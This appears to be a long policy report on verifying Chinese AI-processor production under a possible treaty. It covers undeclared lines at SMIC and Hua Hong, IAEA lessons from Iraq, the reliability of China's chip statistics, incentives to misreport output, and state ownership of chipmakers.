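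There is good evidence that the bridge exists. The evidence that SMIC used it to get around the controls is much weaker, because Patel and colleagues only ask whether anyone believes that the two buildings share nothing. The letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP cites "a recent report" for the bridge, so it adds little independent support.

Even if SMIC had followed every rule, inspectors with access only to the advanced building could not tell which machines had processed the wafers that crossed the bridge and came back. They also could not rule out that other advanced wafers had started and finished next door. A declaration should therefore treat connected buildings as one plant, and the wafer account should cover both buildings.

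### Hua Hong changes category

In March 2026 Reuters reported that Huali, Hua Hong's foundry business, was preparing a 7-nanometre process at Fab 6 in Shanghai. The company's website described Fab 6 as a plant for 22- and 28-nanometre chips. Research had begun there in 2025 with help from SiCarrier, and Huali was aiming for a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Four people told Reuters about the process, three of them said Huawei was involved, and two gave the capacity target. Only one said that Biren was using the line for a prototype. Ahmad and Wagner's report that SMIC is licensing its processes to Hua Hong is consistent with the story. The evidence that Hua Hong was working on advanced chips is therefore strong, but the volume was only planned.

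In late April, the US Commerce Department ordered equipment companies to halt some shipments to two Hua Hong sites that it believed might make China's most advanced chips, Freifeld reported for Reuters. One site was Fab 6. The other, known as 8a, did not appear on the company's website, and sources believed it was under construction.

Hua Hong's new line is about the size of Plant C. Even at a yield of 20%, half that in the earlier example, 3,000 wafers a month would provide dies for 324,000 processors a year. The line also needed no new factory. A declaration in early 2025 that correctly called Fab 6 a mature plant would become false once the 7-nanometre line began production. The state would therefore have to report a change of category before the first advanced wafer entered the line, and inspectors would need to visit mature plants that had the equipment to make such wafers.

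Outside measurements would probably have missed the change. Suppose a plant makes 40,000 mature wafers a month, using 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each, and replaces 2,500 of them with advanced wafers that need twice as much. Its electricity use would rise by about 6%, which a hot summer or a new product could also explain. Making those 2,500 advanced wafers at a hidden site would instead create a new load of about 7 megawatts.

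Corporate records might not help much either. In September 2026, Hua Hong's listed foundry company completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). Investors may now learn more about Huali, but if the company combines the results of all its plants, Fab 6's advanced wafers will be a small part of the total. US officials also lost one way to inspect the group in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security removed Hua Hong Grace from the programme that had allowed them to make on-site reviews.

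### Pilot lines and extra output

Chipmakers develop a new process on a pilot line, which uses the same kinds of machines as a factory and can make chips for sale. At the yield in the earlier example, a pilot line that started 500 wafers a month would supply dies for 108,000 processors a year. A treaty that exempted research lines would need to cap their output well below that.

Tsai and Li report that Huawei has ten research sites in Shenzhen, Dongguan and Qingdao, and that analysts suspect some of small-scale production because of their size. One phase of a Dongguan complex would cost an estimated $4.3 billion. The cost makes the suspicion reasonable, but a building's size is weak evidence of what happens inside it. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed SMIC's research company in Shanghai. It said it was concerned that American tools the company had bought or tried to buy could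 end up supporting production at other plants.

Inspectors inside a research building could learn more from its wafer records. Research usually involves small batches and frequent changes of design or settings. Hundreds of wafers a month with the same AI die, followed by regular shipments to a packaging plant, would look like production.

A declared line has less room for extra output. Chip factories already run day and night, and SMIC's utilisation was 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reducing machine downtime can add only a limited amount. Still, on a line of 20,000 wafers a month, an undeclared 5% would give dies for 18,000 processors a month. Outsiders would see almost nothing, but inspectors already watch this line and would have a good chance of noticing if they had a wafer account and a record of what left the building.

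### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, including a plant at Tarmiya that the agency had never visited.

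Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings close to the ones inspectors knew. Iraq had developed enrichment methods there and separated a few grams of plutonium. The inspectors' checks on the declared material were accurate, but their routine visits did not include the other buildings.

Information from a defector helped expose Iraq's enrichment programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in early July.

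In response, the IAEA's board decided in 1992 that states should report a new nuclear plant when they decide to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrives. Countries that accept the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, must also describe every building on a nuclear site, report certain research that uses no nuclear material, and declare the manufacture and export of key equipment. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to enter other buildings at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site. They may also take samples to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

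Most of these rules would suit chip factories. Hua Hong would declare 8a when it decided to build it, SMIC would show its joined buildings on one site plan, and Chinese toolmakers would report where each lithography machine went. Sampling would not carry over. A swab can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but finding silicon or photoresist would not reveal advanced production, because both are present in every chip factory.

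Even with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that it has found no indication of undeclared activity. As a nuclear-weapon state, China accepted a narrower version in 2002, which mostly covers its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. It has never accepted a comparable search for undeclared plants across its own territory.

### Where undeclared production is most likely

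Advanced work in a plant declared as mature is the most plausible way to produce hundreds of thousands of undeclared processors a year. The building, power supply and engineers are already there, and Hua Hong's plans suggest a mature producer can attempt the change within about two years. Connected buildings, like SMIC's, make it easier. A pilot line could also make undeclared processors, though probably fewer. A completely hidden factory is the least plausible of the larger cases today, but it will become more plausible if China can equip one with its own machines.

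An undeclared production line would be harder to detect at a known site than in a hidden factory. A hidden factory is hard to build without anyone noticing, and once inspectors find it, the failure to declare it is a violation. At a known site, inspectors already expect gas deliveries, new machines and engineers arriving for work, so every sign of an undeclared line has an innocent explanation. They have to go inside and establish what the machines are making.

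People who work on an undeclared line would know that it exists. Insiders were important in both Iraq and the reporting on Hua Hong, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts whistleblowers at the top of its list of ways to find covert AI projects. It proposes secure channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If the agreement made each plant's entry in the declaration public, an engineer at Fab 6 could spot a missing line by comparing the entry with the plant itself, though an engineer at a hidden factory might not know that the declaration had left it out.

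## China's official statistics on chip output

Every month, China's National Bureau of Statistics surveys the country's larger industrial companies and publishes a national total for the integrated circuits they made. The published total would be an obvious figure to compare with a declaration because the series is much older than any proposal for an AI agreement, but it is almost useless for AI processors. The company returns behind it could be much more useful.

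### What the bureau counts

Companies in China made 484.28 billion chips in 2025, 10.9% more than in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) gives the official count for 2015 as 108.72 billion. Output in the first ten months of 2026 was higher than in all of 2025.

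| Period in 2026 | Chips made (billions) | Published growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April | 48.1 | 22.1% |
| June | 51.7 | 18.8% |
| October | 53.2 | 21.9% |
| January to June | 279.8 | 23.1% |
| January to October | 497.6 | 23.0% |

The figures up to June come from the bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in April 2026* and *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026*. The October figures come from its full table, reposted in 金融界's *国家统计局：10月份规模以上工业增加值增长4.8%* (2026). *中国9月规模以上工业增加值同比增速反弹至5.5%* (叶, 2026) gives growth of 18.4% for September.

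The survey covers industrial companies with at least 20 million yuan a year in main business revenue, which Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026) converts to about $3 million. A working AI chip factory would be very unlikely to earn less than that. Plant C, the undeclared factory in the earlier examples, would take in about $71 million a year even at SMIC's average price per wafer, which mostly reflects much simpler chips. But the survey might miss a research institute with a pilot line if the bureau didn't class it as an industrial company.

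The total also includes output from foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's flash memory factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix's DRAM factory in Wuxi. It therefore measures production on Chinese territory, as a production declaration would.

### A million controllers and a million AI processors

The bureau counts chips by the piece, so the controller in an electric toothbrush counts as one, and presumably so does a finished AI processor. The table below compares a million of each with a million phone processors, using the dies-per-wafer formula and the defect density assumed earlier for SMIC. The controller's size and 95% yield are also assumptions.

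| Product | Wafers needed for a million | Added to the official count |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, 2 mm² | 30 | 1 million |
| Phone processor, 140 mm² | 3,100 | 1 million |
| AI processor, two dies of 400 mm² | 37,000 | 1 million |

A million pieces is also tiny compared with China's total chip output. China made more than 1.5 billion chips a day in the first half of 2026, according to *China's integrated circuit output rises 23.1% in first half* (郑, 2026). That is about a million a minute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, which is less than a minute and a half of national output at that rate.

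China's official statistics on chip output are too coarse to reveal discrepancies of a few million chips. China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes monthly output in units of 100 million chips, so rounding alone can put each figure off by up to 50 million. The annual communiqué rounds to the nearest 10 million, which still allows an error of up to 5 million.

The official chip count can fall even as AI chip production rises. If SMIC moved 1,000 wafers from phone processors to AI dies of 400 square millimetres, its output would fall from 320,000 working phone chips to 54,000 dies, enough for 27,000 processors. The count would also fall if CXMT switched from ordinary memory to HBM, because each wafer would supply about 16 stacks instead of hundreds of separate chips.

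In a comment that 中金在线 reposted as *国家统计局工业司首席统计师孙晓解读2026年10月份工业生产数据* (2026), the bureau's chief industrial statistician, Sun Xiao, credited the rapid development of "AI+" for October's 21.9% rise. AI may well have driven the growth, but that doesn't mean China made more AI processors. SMIC's co-chief executive also attributed higher sales to AI, and he was referring to power-management, memory and controller chips.

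### Growth rates that do not match the levels

The bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in October 2025* put output that month at 41.8 billion chips. The October 2026 figure is 27% higher, yet the published growth rate is 21.9%. For the first ten months, the published output figures imply growth of 29%, but the published rate is 23.0%. A 23.0% rate implies that the bureau compared 2026 with about 404.6 billion chips for the same months of 2025, 18 billion more than it published at the time.

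In its notes, the bureau attributes the mismatch to yearly changes in which companies are above the revenue threshold, as some grow into the group and others shrink or close. For a fair comparison, it calculates growth for a group of companies that is as consistent as possible from one year to the next, so the growth rate is the better guide to change over time. The published rate can also be higher than the rate implied by the output levels. The bureau originally put 2024 output at 451.4 billion, so the levels for 2024 and 2025 imply growth of 7.3%, less than the published 10.9%.

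A revision in autumn 2025 is harder to explain. The bureau's *Industrial Production Operation in August 2025* gave output of 342.9 billion chips for January to August, including 42.5 billion in August. The October release gave 386.6 billion for January to October. Subtracting October's 41.8 billion leaves 344.8 billion for the first nine months, and therefore only 1.9 billion for September, which is implausibly low. If September was an ordinary month, the bureau had cut about 40 billion chips, more than a tenth, from its figures for the earlier months.

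Comparison figures for 2024 calculated from the growth rates also leave almost no output for September of that year. The bureau seems to have removed similar amounts from both years, as would happen if it dropped a large company from the survey, changed what that company should count, or found that some chips had been counted twice. The notes to the October release give only the general reasons for changes in coverage and don't mention the revision.

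The bureau later made a smaller adjustment. Its *Industrial Production Operation in November 2025* listed output of 431.8 billion chips from January through November, and its *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* listed 48.1 billion for December. The official total for the year is 4.4 billion higher than the sum of these figures.

The bureau published all the figures that reveal this, so none of it looks like concealment. But the autumn revision alone was more than 25,000 times Huawei's expected 2026 output of AI processors.

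### Double counting

Most chips pass through at least two companies. If SMIC reports a die and JCET reports the same die after packaging it, the national total counts that chip twice. The bureau acknowledges a narrower form of double counting, in which some company groups reported the same output in more than one region. It says it has eliminated these duplicates after specific surveys.

The notes to China's official chip output statistics define which companies must report, but not the stage of production at which a chip counts. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that some chips are counted twice, once by a foundry and again by a separate packager, but there is no public proof of this.

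AI processors would make the ambiguity worse. A processor with two dies and eight HBM stacks counts as one piece if only the packaging plant reports it, but as 11 if SMIC also reports the dies and CXMT the stacks. With eight DRAM layers and a base die in each stack, counting every die separately would give 74.

### Local officials

Chinese officials have long had reason to report good economic figures, because growth targets affect their careers, and some have invented output. In 2013 the National Bureau of Statistics announced that Henglan, a town in Guangdong, had inflated its companies' industrial output almost fourfold. In 2018 Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. That figure covered companies above the same revenue threshold as the chip survey.

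No comparable case involving chips has become public. Local governments want to show progress in semiconductors, so some may have inflated their counts, but this is an inference from their behaviour elsewhere. Officials chasing a growth target would overstate output, whereas an AI agreement would mainly have to guard against understatement.

### What research on Chinese statistics has found

The best-known study of local misreporting is *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019). It starts from the fact that provincial GDP figures add up to more than national GDP, because the National Bureau of Statistics adjusts local figures downwards. The adjustment had averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s, and on the production side, industry accounted for all of it.

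"A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts" tests whether the National Bureau of Statistics corrects enough for inflated local output figures. It re-estimates output from value-added tax records, which are less prone to inflation because a company that overstates its sales owes more tax. It also uses indicators that local officials would find harder to manipulate, such as electricity use and night-time lights seen from satellites. The paper finds that the bureau's corrections were about right until 2008 but too small afterwards, and that official figures overstated growth by almost two percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016.

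Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* They tested how well combinations of Chinese indicators, including industrial production and electricity, tracked other countries' reported exports to China, a benchmark that Chinese officials don't control. They found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable at capturing the economy's ups and downs, although GDP itself had been suspiciously smooth since 2013 and added little information beyond the other indicators.

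The two findings are compatible. A series can rise and fall at the right times even if its level is too high.

The two studies' methods are more applicable to chips than their results. Both studies examined money values across the whole economy, which depend on price adjustments that a count of chips doesn't need, and neither tested the output of a single product. But inspectors could use the same methods to compare the sum of provincial chip counts with the national total, or to check a factory's declared output against its tax invoices. An invoice from SMIC to Huawei would be particularly useful if it gave the product and quantity, since both companies would have had to record the sale.

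Even if the bureau's statistics were found to be very accurate, they would not help much in verifying the output of AI processors. An error of 1% would be excellent for an economic statistic, but in the 2025 chip count it amounts to 4.8 billion chips.

### Customs data and missing series

Officials can also stop publishing a series when it becomes awkward. The bureau suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after a run of record highs, and brought it back five months later with a new definition. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that hundreds of other official series had disappeared. Officials still publish the national chip count, perhaps because it keeps growing. SMIC's breakdown of revenue by process, which the company no longer publishes, would be more useful to a verifier.

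Customs data also give the value of chips traded and the trading partners. In October 2026, chip exports reached $39.6 billion, 137.1% more than a year earlier, according to 金融界's *海关总署：10月集成电路出口395.94亿美元 同比增137.1%* (2026). If the number of exported chips grew about as fast as production, their average price almost doubled. Rising memory prices probably explain much of that, but a shift to more advanced chips would have the same effect on the total.

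China's chip exports passed 1 trillion yuan for the first time in 2024, although imports were still twice as high, according to MERICS's *Semiconductors*. Customs counted about 298 billion exported chips that year, so the average price was only roughly half a dollar per chip.

Detailed trade records separate memory from processors, which the bureau's total does not. But the international customs code puts processors and controllers under one heading, so the records don't distinguish an AI chip from a toothbrush chip. They also omit chips made and sold within China, such as an Ascend sold to a Chinese cloud company, and smugglers file inaccurate customs forms.

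Customs records are more useful for tracking what goes into a factory. Chinese customs lists lithography machines separately, and the average price roughly indicates whether a shipment contained immersion machines or older ones. Inspectors could compare China's recorded imports with Dutch and Japanese exports, much as Fernald and colleagues did for the whole economy. A large gap would be worth investigating, though it can also arise without deception when goods pass through Hong Kong or another third country.

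### Could the figures support a declaration?

The published national count could not confirm a declaration of AI processors and could expose only an absurd one. A declaration could omit 10 million processors, more than six times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, and the omission would still be within the rounding error of October's figure.

Provincial figures are slightly more useful where the local industry is small. CEIC's *China Industrial Production*, which republishes the bureau's data, shows that Anhui, CXMT's home province, made only 290,000 chips in December 2011. Plant C's 45,000 processors a month would have been noticeable in that total. In March 2025 Anhui made 779 million chips, and Plant C's output would have added 0.006%.

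A declaration could be compared with the company's own return to the statistics bureau. SMIC South, which runs SMIC's most advanced line, is a separate company, so its return might cover few other chips. If it declared 20,000 wafers a month, all for phone processors, with 320 working dies per wafer, it should have reported 6.4 million pieces to the bureau. If half the wafers had really gone to AI dies of 400 square millimetres, the number would have been about 3.7 million. The comparison would work only if foundries report working dies, which is unclear from the bureau's notes.

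Once an agreement was in force, a company could make its statistical return match its declaration. It would find returns from earlier years harder to explain away, because it filed them before it had a treaty limit in mind. If an agreement used 2025 as a baseline, for instance, those returns could help establish how many dies SMIC made for Huawei that year. Chinese statistics law keeps such returns confidential, so Beijing would have to agree to release them.

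## Reasons for a sanctioned producer to overstate or understate output

Even production figures that predate an AI agreement may be biased. A sanctioned chipmaker always has some audience that will act on the output it reports, and different audiences reward different figures.

| Audience | What it can do with the figure | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| US and allied export-control officials | Tighten or relax controls | Down, to look harmless, or up, to make controls look futile |
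| Central government | Hand out money, orders and promotions | Up |
| Local governments | Grant land and subsidies | Up, especially for plans |
| Investors | Buy or sell the shares | Up, as far as securities law allows |
| Customers | Wait for Chinese chips or look elsewhere | Up, though talk of shortages can bring early orders |
| Rivals | Expand, cut prices or hire away engineers | Up to discourage them, down to avoid attracting them |
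| Treaty partners | Set limits and punish breaches | Depends on the rule |

Observers disagree about whether Beijing wants Washington to overestimate or underestimate Chinese chipmaking. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, argues that Huawei and the Chinese government have "every incentive to sandbag", or play down what Huawei and SMIC can do. If Chinese chipmaking looked weak, American officials might see little harm in relaxing export controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the White House, argues the opposite in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025. He says China is running a propaganda campaign to persuade the West that its controls are futile, which requires Chinese chipmaking to look strong.

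Overstating and understating output are both strategies for getting the controls lifted, so knowing that Beijing wants this doesn't help an outsider decide whether to adjust a Chinese figure up or down.

Within the Chinese government, the pressure is more clearly to overstate output. McGuire doubts that anyone shows Xi Jinping the figures on how far behind China is, because officials in an authoritarian system prefer to bring good news. China's leaders could therefore sign an exaggerated declaration that they believe is accurate.

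### How the best report depends on the rule

Suppose a state's factories make 1 million AI processors this year and could make 1.5 million in each of the next five years (these figures are invented). The table shows the most profitable false report under each of three rules, assuming that nobody checks the report and that 1.5 million is the highest figure anyone would believe for this year.

| Rule | Yearly output if the state is honest | Most profitable false report | Yearly output after the false report |
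|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of 800,000 a year | 800,000 | 800,000 every year | 1.5 million |
| A limit of 80% of this year's declared output | 800,000 | 1.5 million this year | 1.2 million |
| Export controls that tighten if this year's declaration reaches 900,000, and then hold output to 700,000 | 700,000 | 899,000, or no figure at all | 1.5 million |

Under the cap, the state has reason to understate output. Under the percentage limit, it has reason to overstate output until the baseline year ends and to understate it afterward. If export controls are triggered by capability, it has reason to report nothing rather than give a false figure that inspectors could later disprove.

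A real producer may face several rules at once. If the percentage limit and the export controls both applied, declaring 1.5 million processors would set the limit at 1.2 million, but the controls would hold the factories to 700,000, the same output as under an honest declaration. The best lie would be to declare 899,000, which would set the limit at about 719,000 and gain the producer only 19,000 processors a year. If weaker controls still let the factories make 1.2 million, exaggerating would again gain it 400,000 a year.

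### HSMC and the price of a better process

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) is an extreme case of exaggerating to win subsidies. A Beijing company and the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, set it up in November 2017. Its backers boasted that the plant would make 30,000 wafers a month on a 14-nanometre process (Zhang 2021, *China's semiconductors*), but it had produced no chips by March 2021.

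In *Billion Dollar Heist*, Boyd translates an investigation by the Chinese outlet 36Kr in which an employee asks why HSMC wanted to start with such a difficult process. Cao Shan, a founder, reportedly replied that 65-nanometre chips would make the company worth 8 billion yuan, and 14-nanometre chips 120 billion, 15 times as much. The bolder claim cost the founders nothing, since their side had paid none of the 1.8 billion yuan it had promised, while the district had put in 6.5 billion by January 2019. In December 2019 HSMC held a ceremony for its new ASML lithography machine. A month later it mortgaged the machine, still unused, for 580 million yuan.

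36Kr calls the project a scam, but its reporting also allows a more charitable reading. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-Yi, who had led research at TSMC, and ASML reportedly called his engineers the best team it had seen in mainland China. Industry insiders also told 36Kr that fraud in local chip projects is hard to prove, because technical trouble or official interference can also leave a factory empty. Whether or not the project was a scam, the more advanced plan attracted more money.

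HSMC exaggerated its plans, but it produced nothing, as any visitor could have confirmed. The case is therefore weak evidence that a working company like SMIC would inflate its wafer counts. It is a stronger reason not to use planned capacity as a treaty baseline. Local officials might not correct an inflated plan even after discovering that it was inflated. KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* quotes an investor who says that local governments that find fraud absorb the losses "and stop talking about it".

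### What Huawei has told the public

On 10 June 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Ren said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones. Schneider thinks Ren was probably understating Huawei's progress on purpose. But Ren may have been telling the truth. Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) points out that his remarks largely matched a report of real problems with the chips, including overheating.

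Later in the interview, Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking them and linking them in clusters could match the state of the art. His earlier remark could reassure officials in Washington, and this one could reassure Chinese customers. Ren gave no production figure, so the interview is evidence of how Huawei describes its technology, but not of whether it understates its output.

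Three months later Huawei was much more specific. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, gave specifications and launch dates for Ascend chips up to the end of 2028. Huawei may have wanted to advertise the failure of the controls, but customers also need these details to plan a data centre. The speech was not uniformly boastful either, since Xu repeated that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". McGuire used the same roadmap as evidence that the controls were working, because it included no chip better than the 910C until late 2027.

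The roadmap did not include yearly production. Xu said that Huawei had deployed more than 300 systems, each with up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 115,000 processors, but the actual total could be higher because there were more than 300 systems, or lower because some may have had fewer than 384 processors.

In May 2026, shortly before President Trump visited Beijing, state television's main evening news showed Ren guiding Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang through Huawei's chip research laboratory in Shanghai, which Chinese state media had never shown before. The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026) calls the broadcast "a negotiating tactic disguised as a news segment", aimed at the American delegation. The argument rests almost entirely on timing, which the article reports inconsistently. It puts the broadcast on a Friday and Trump's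 arrival on the following Tuesday, but describes the gap as 48 hours.

The broadcast may have been routine, since the programme regularly covers senior leaders' visits and Ding oversees science and technology policy. Beijing could also have intended it as both routine coverage and a show of strength. Either way, the broadcast did not disclose what the laboratory was developing or anything that would help a verifier estimate production.

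Huawei made similar statements in September 2026. David Wang, another rotating chairman, said the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips, to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many chips each system contained. A thousand systems would contain 384,000 chips at 384 each, but more than 8 million at 8,192 each, the maximum Huawei had announced for its Ascend 950 system. The higher total is over five times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 production. Customers had bought fewer than three systems each on average, compared with about 15 a year earlier, so many of the newer systems are probably small.

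ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Xu also said Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, although the company conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to gather. This is an easy boast to make without revealing a number, because a company can outsell a nearly absent rival at almost any level of output. The Next Web had reported in May that Nvidia's permission to sell its H200 in China had so far produced no revenue.

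At the same event, Huawei brought forward the launch of one version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The admission may be candid, or it may encourage customers to order early. Huawei is open about performance and dates but vague about quantity, as a company might be if it wanted customers without attracting more controls. This is also normal commercial secrecy, and Huawei's public statements don't show which explanation is right.

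### The jump in OPEC's oil reserves

Oil is a test case for the claim that producers inflate a figure when it might become a baseline. OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, began giving its members individual production quotas in 1982. In the following years, members argued over whether countries with larger reserves (oil they could profitably extract) should get larger quotas.

Declared reserves then jumped. Kuwait's rose from about 67 billion barrels to 93 billion in 1984, those of the United Arab Emirates from 33 billion to 97 billion in 1986, and Saudi Arabia's from 170 billion to 255 billion in 1988. Iran, Iraq and Venezuela also announced large increases. No discoveries were large enough to explain the changes, and several members left their new figures almost unchanged for years while they pumped billions of barrels.

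This fits the baseline argument well, but there are other explanations. Governments had taken over their oil industries from Western companies whose estimates may have been too cautious, and new technology made more oil recoverable. OPEC also never published a formula for turning reserves into quotas, so a higher reserve figure strengthened a member's bargaining position but did not guarantee a larger quota.

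Chinese chipmakers should be less tempted to exaggerate their output than OPEC members were to exaggerate their oil reserves. Outsiders had little chance to check estimates of oil underground, whereas last year's chip production leaves invoices, test records and the chips themselves. OPEC members also risked little by reporting large reserves, but a high Chinese figure could bring tighter export controls. Among chipmakers' claims, the temptation should be strongest for capacity, which is harder to check than output.

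OPEC's experience also supports the other half of the model. Once members had quotas, they had reason to understate their oil production. OPEC now publishes both the governments' own figures and an average of outside estimates, and it uses the outside estimates to judge whether members have complied.

### Foreign estimates have audiences too

American officials who defend export controls benefit from low estimates of Chinese output, such as the Commerce Department's 200,000 for 2025, while chip exporters benefit from high ones. McGuire says this got worse when Washington began to consider selling China chips slightly better than the best Chinese one, which gave American companies a reason to "completely overhype" their Chinese competitors. Schneider notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credited Huawei with cutting Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, and that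 The Information found little data to confirm this. Huang's claim could still be true, since controls that keep Nvidia out of China leave more customers for Huawei.

Advocates of tighter controls need to show both that the existing ones work and that China remains a threat. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) written testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the controls on chipmaking equipment as "working—but not well enough". A low estimate of Chinese output supports the claim that the controls are working, while a high one, such as 800,000, supports the claim that they aren't working well enough.

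In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire acknowledged "legitimate uncertainty" but still chose the lower figures. He cited a report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 chips in 2026, inferred that it was making 300,000 in 2025, and said this validated the Commerce estimate. But the 300,000 left out the 910Bs, which could have brought the total to 700,000.

American estimates also come from an interested party, so inspectors should not treat them as a neutral benchmark. If a Chinese declaration disagreed with an American estimate, inspectors would need to know how many wafers, what yield and how much old stock the Americans had assumed.

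### Rules that make lying less attractive

The simplest improvement is to use a past year as the baseline. If governments signed an agreement in 2027 and based its limits on 2025 output, China could not rush extra wafers into production to raise the baseline. It could still count processors made with stockpiled TSMC dies as its own output, but inspectors could check that claim against the companies' earlier tax and statistical returns.

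China would probably object that its output has grown since. OPEC and its partners ran into this problem after they based their 2020 production cuts mostly on output in October 2018. The United Arab Emirates had since expanded its capacity, and in 2021 it held up a new deal until the others agreed to raise its baseline. Governments could instead negotiate a fixed limit that doesn't depend on declared output. Exaggerating its output might still help China in the negotiations, but it would no longer raise the limit automatically.

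Penalties could deter false reports if inspectors had a good chance of finding them. Suppose that a state caught lying loses everything it gained and pays a further penalty $F$. If the lie would gain $G$ and inspectors catch it with probability $p$, lying doesn't pay when

$$F > G\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example, exaggerating the baseline yields an extra 400,000 processors a year, or 2 million over five years. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed another 2 million processors. If the chance is 10%, it has to exceed 18 million, which no agreement could collect, because an honest state's whole allowance for the five years is 4 million. Taking away that entire allowance would deter the exaggeration only if inspectors had a better than one-in-three chance of detecting it.

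Penalties should apply to both overstatement and understatement. Otherwise, a state would have reason to overstate output in the baseline year if only understatement were punished, or could safely understate it afterwards if only overstatement were. Small errors in yield are inevitable, so penalties should start above an agreed margin, and companies should have some months to correct a figure without punishment. As with the IAEA's mailbox declarations, that period would have to end before inspectors revealed which records they intended to check.

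None of this would help much with the third rule in the example, where an honest figure brings tighter export controls. A state in that position would weigh the penalty for lying against the harm from telling the truth, and Washington would have to make honest reporting less harmful to the state before penalties could work.

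## Whether a declaration is credible when the state owns the chipmaker

National and local governments in China are among the largest shareholders of both SMIC and CXMT. If Washington doubted a Chinese declaration and asked the two companies to confirm the figures, a sceptic would give their agreement no weight, because the state would be confirming its own figures.

### Who owns the producers

SMIC has no controlling shareholder. According to its interim report, the state-owned telecoms group CICT held 13.50% of the shares at the end of June 2026, and the first two phases of the national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, held another 8.29%. The state's total stake could be higher than these combined holdings of about 22%, because a Hong Kong nominee company holds most of the other shares for investors not named in the report.

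The state has a much larger share of SMIC South, which runs SMIC's most advanced line. In December 2025, SMIC South's owners and some new investors agreed to put in another $7.8 billion, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). After the deal, SMIC would hold 41.6% of the enlarged company, the three phases of the Big Fund 32.6% and two Shanghai government funds 19.2%, according to SMIC's announcement. State funds would thus directly own more than half of China's best-known advanced line. The state also owns 22% of SMIC, which would bring its total share of the line to about 61%.

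CXMT has no controlling shareholder either. Before it listed, its largest shareholder was a Hefei investment partnership with 21.67%, according to TechNode's *Chinese storage giant ChangXin Memory begins IPO counseling* (2025). A company controlled by the city of Hefei owned nearly half of that partnership and another 11.71% of CXMT directly. Wang and colleagues put the combined stake of state investment vehicles at more than 30% by the time of the listing. The share sale then diluted existing holders, with new shares making up roughly 10% of the total, according to CCPIT's *CXMT releases IPO prospectus as China accelerates tech sector listings* (2026).

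Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026) estimates that the Hefei government's group of shareholders had a paper profit of 1.16 trillion yuan after CXMT's first day of trading, when the company was worth 3.3 trillion yuan. A profit that large implies a stake of at least 35%, so Caixin may be counting some holders that Wang and colleagues leave out.

China Resources controls the packaging company JCET with a stake of only about 22.5%. Shenzhen's city government backs SwaySure, which TechRadar calls state-controlled without giving the size of the state's stake. SwaySure isn't publicly listed, so outsiders have no shareholder report to check.

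Huawei says that its employees own it. On paper, a trade union committee holds about 99% of the parent company, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds most of the rest. In 2019 the scholars Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that employees have only a contractual right to share in profits. Official bodies supervise Chinese trade unions, so Balding and Clarke reasoned that Huawei might in effect be state-owned if the union really owned the shares. Huawei replied that the union committee is a legal vehicle for the employees' shares, and that employee shareholders elect the representatives who choose the board.

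### Ownership, control and subsidy

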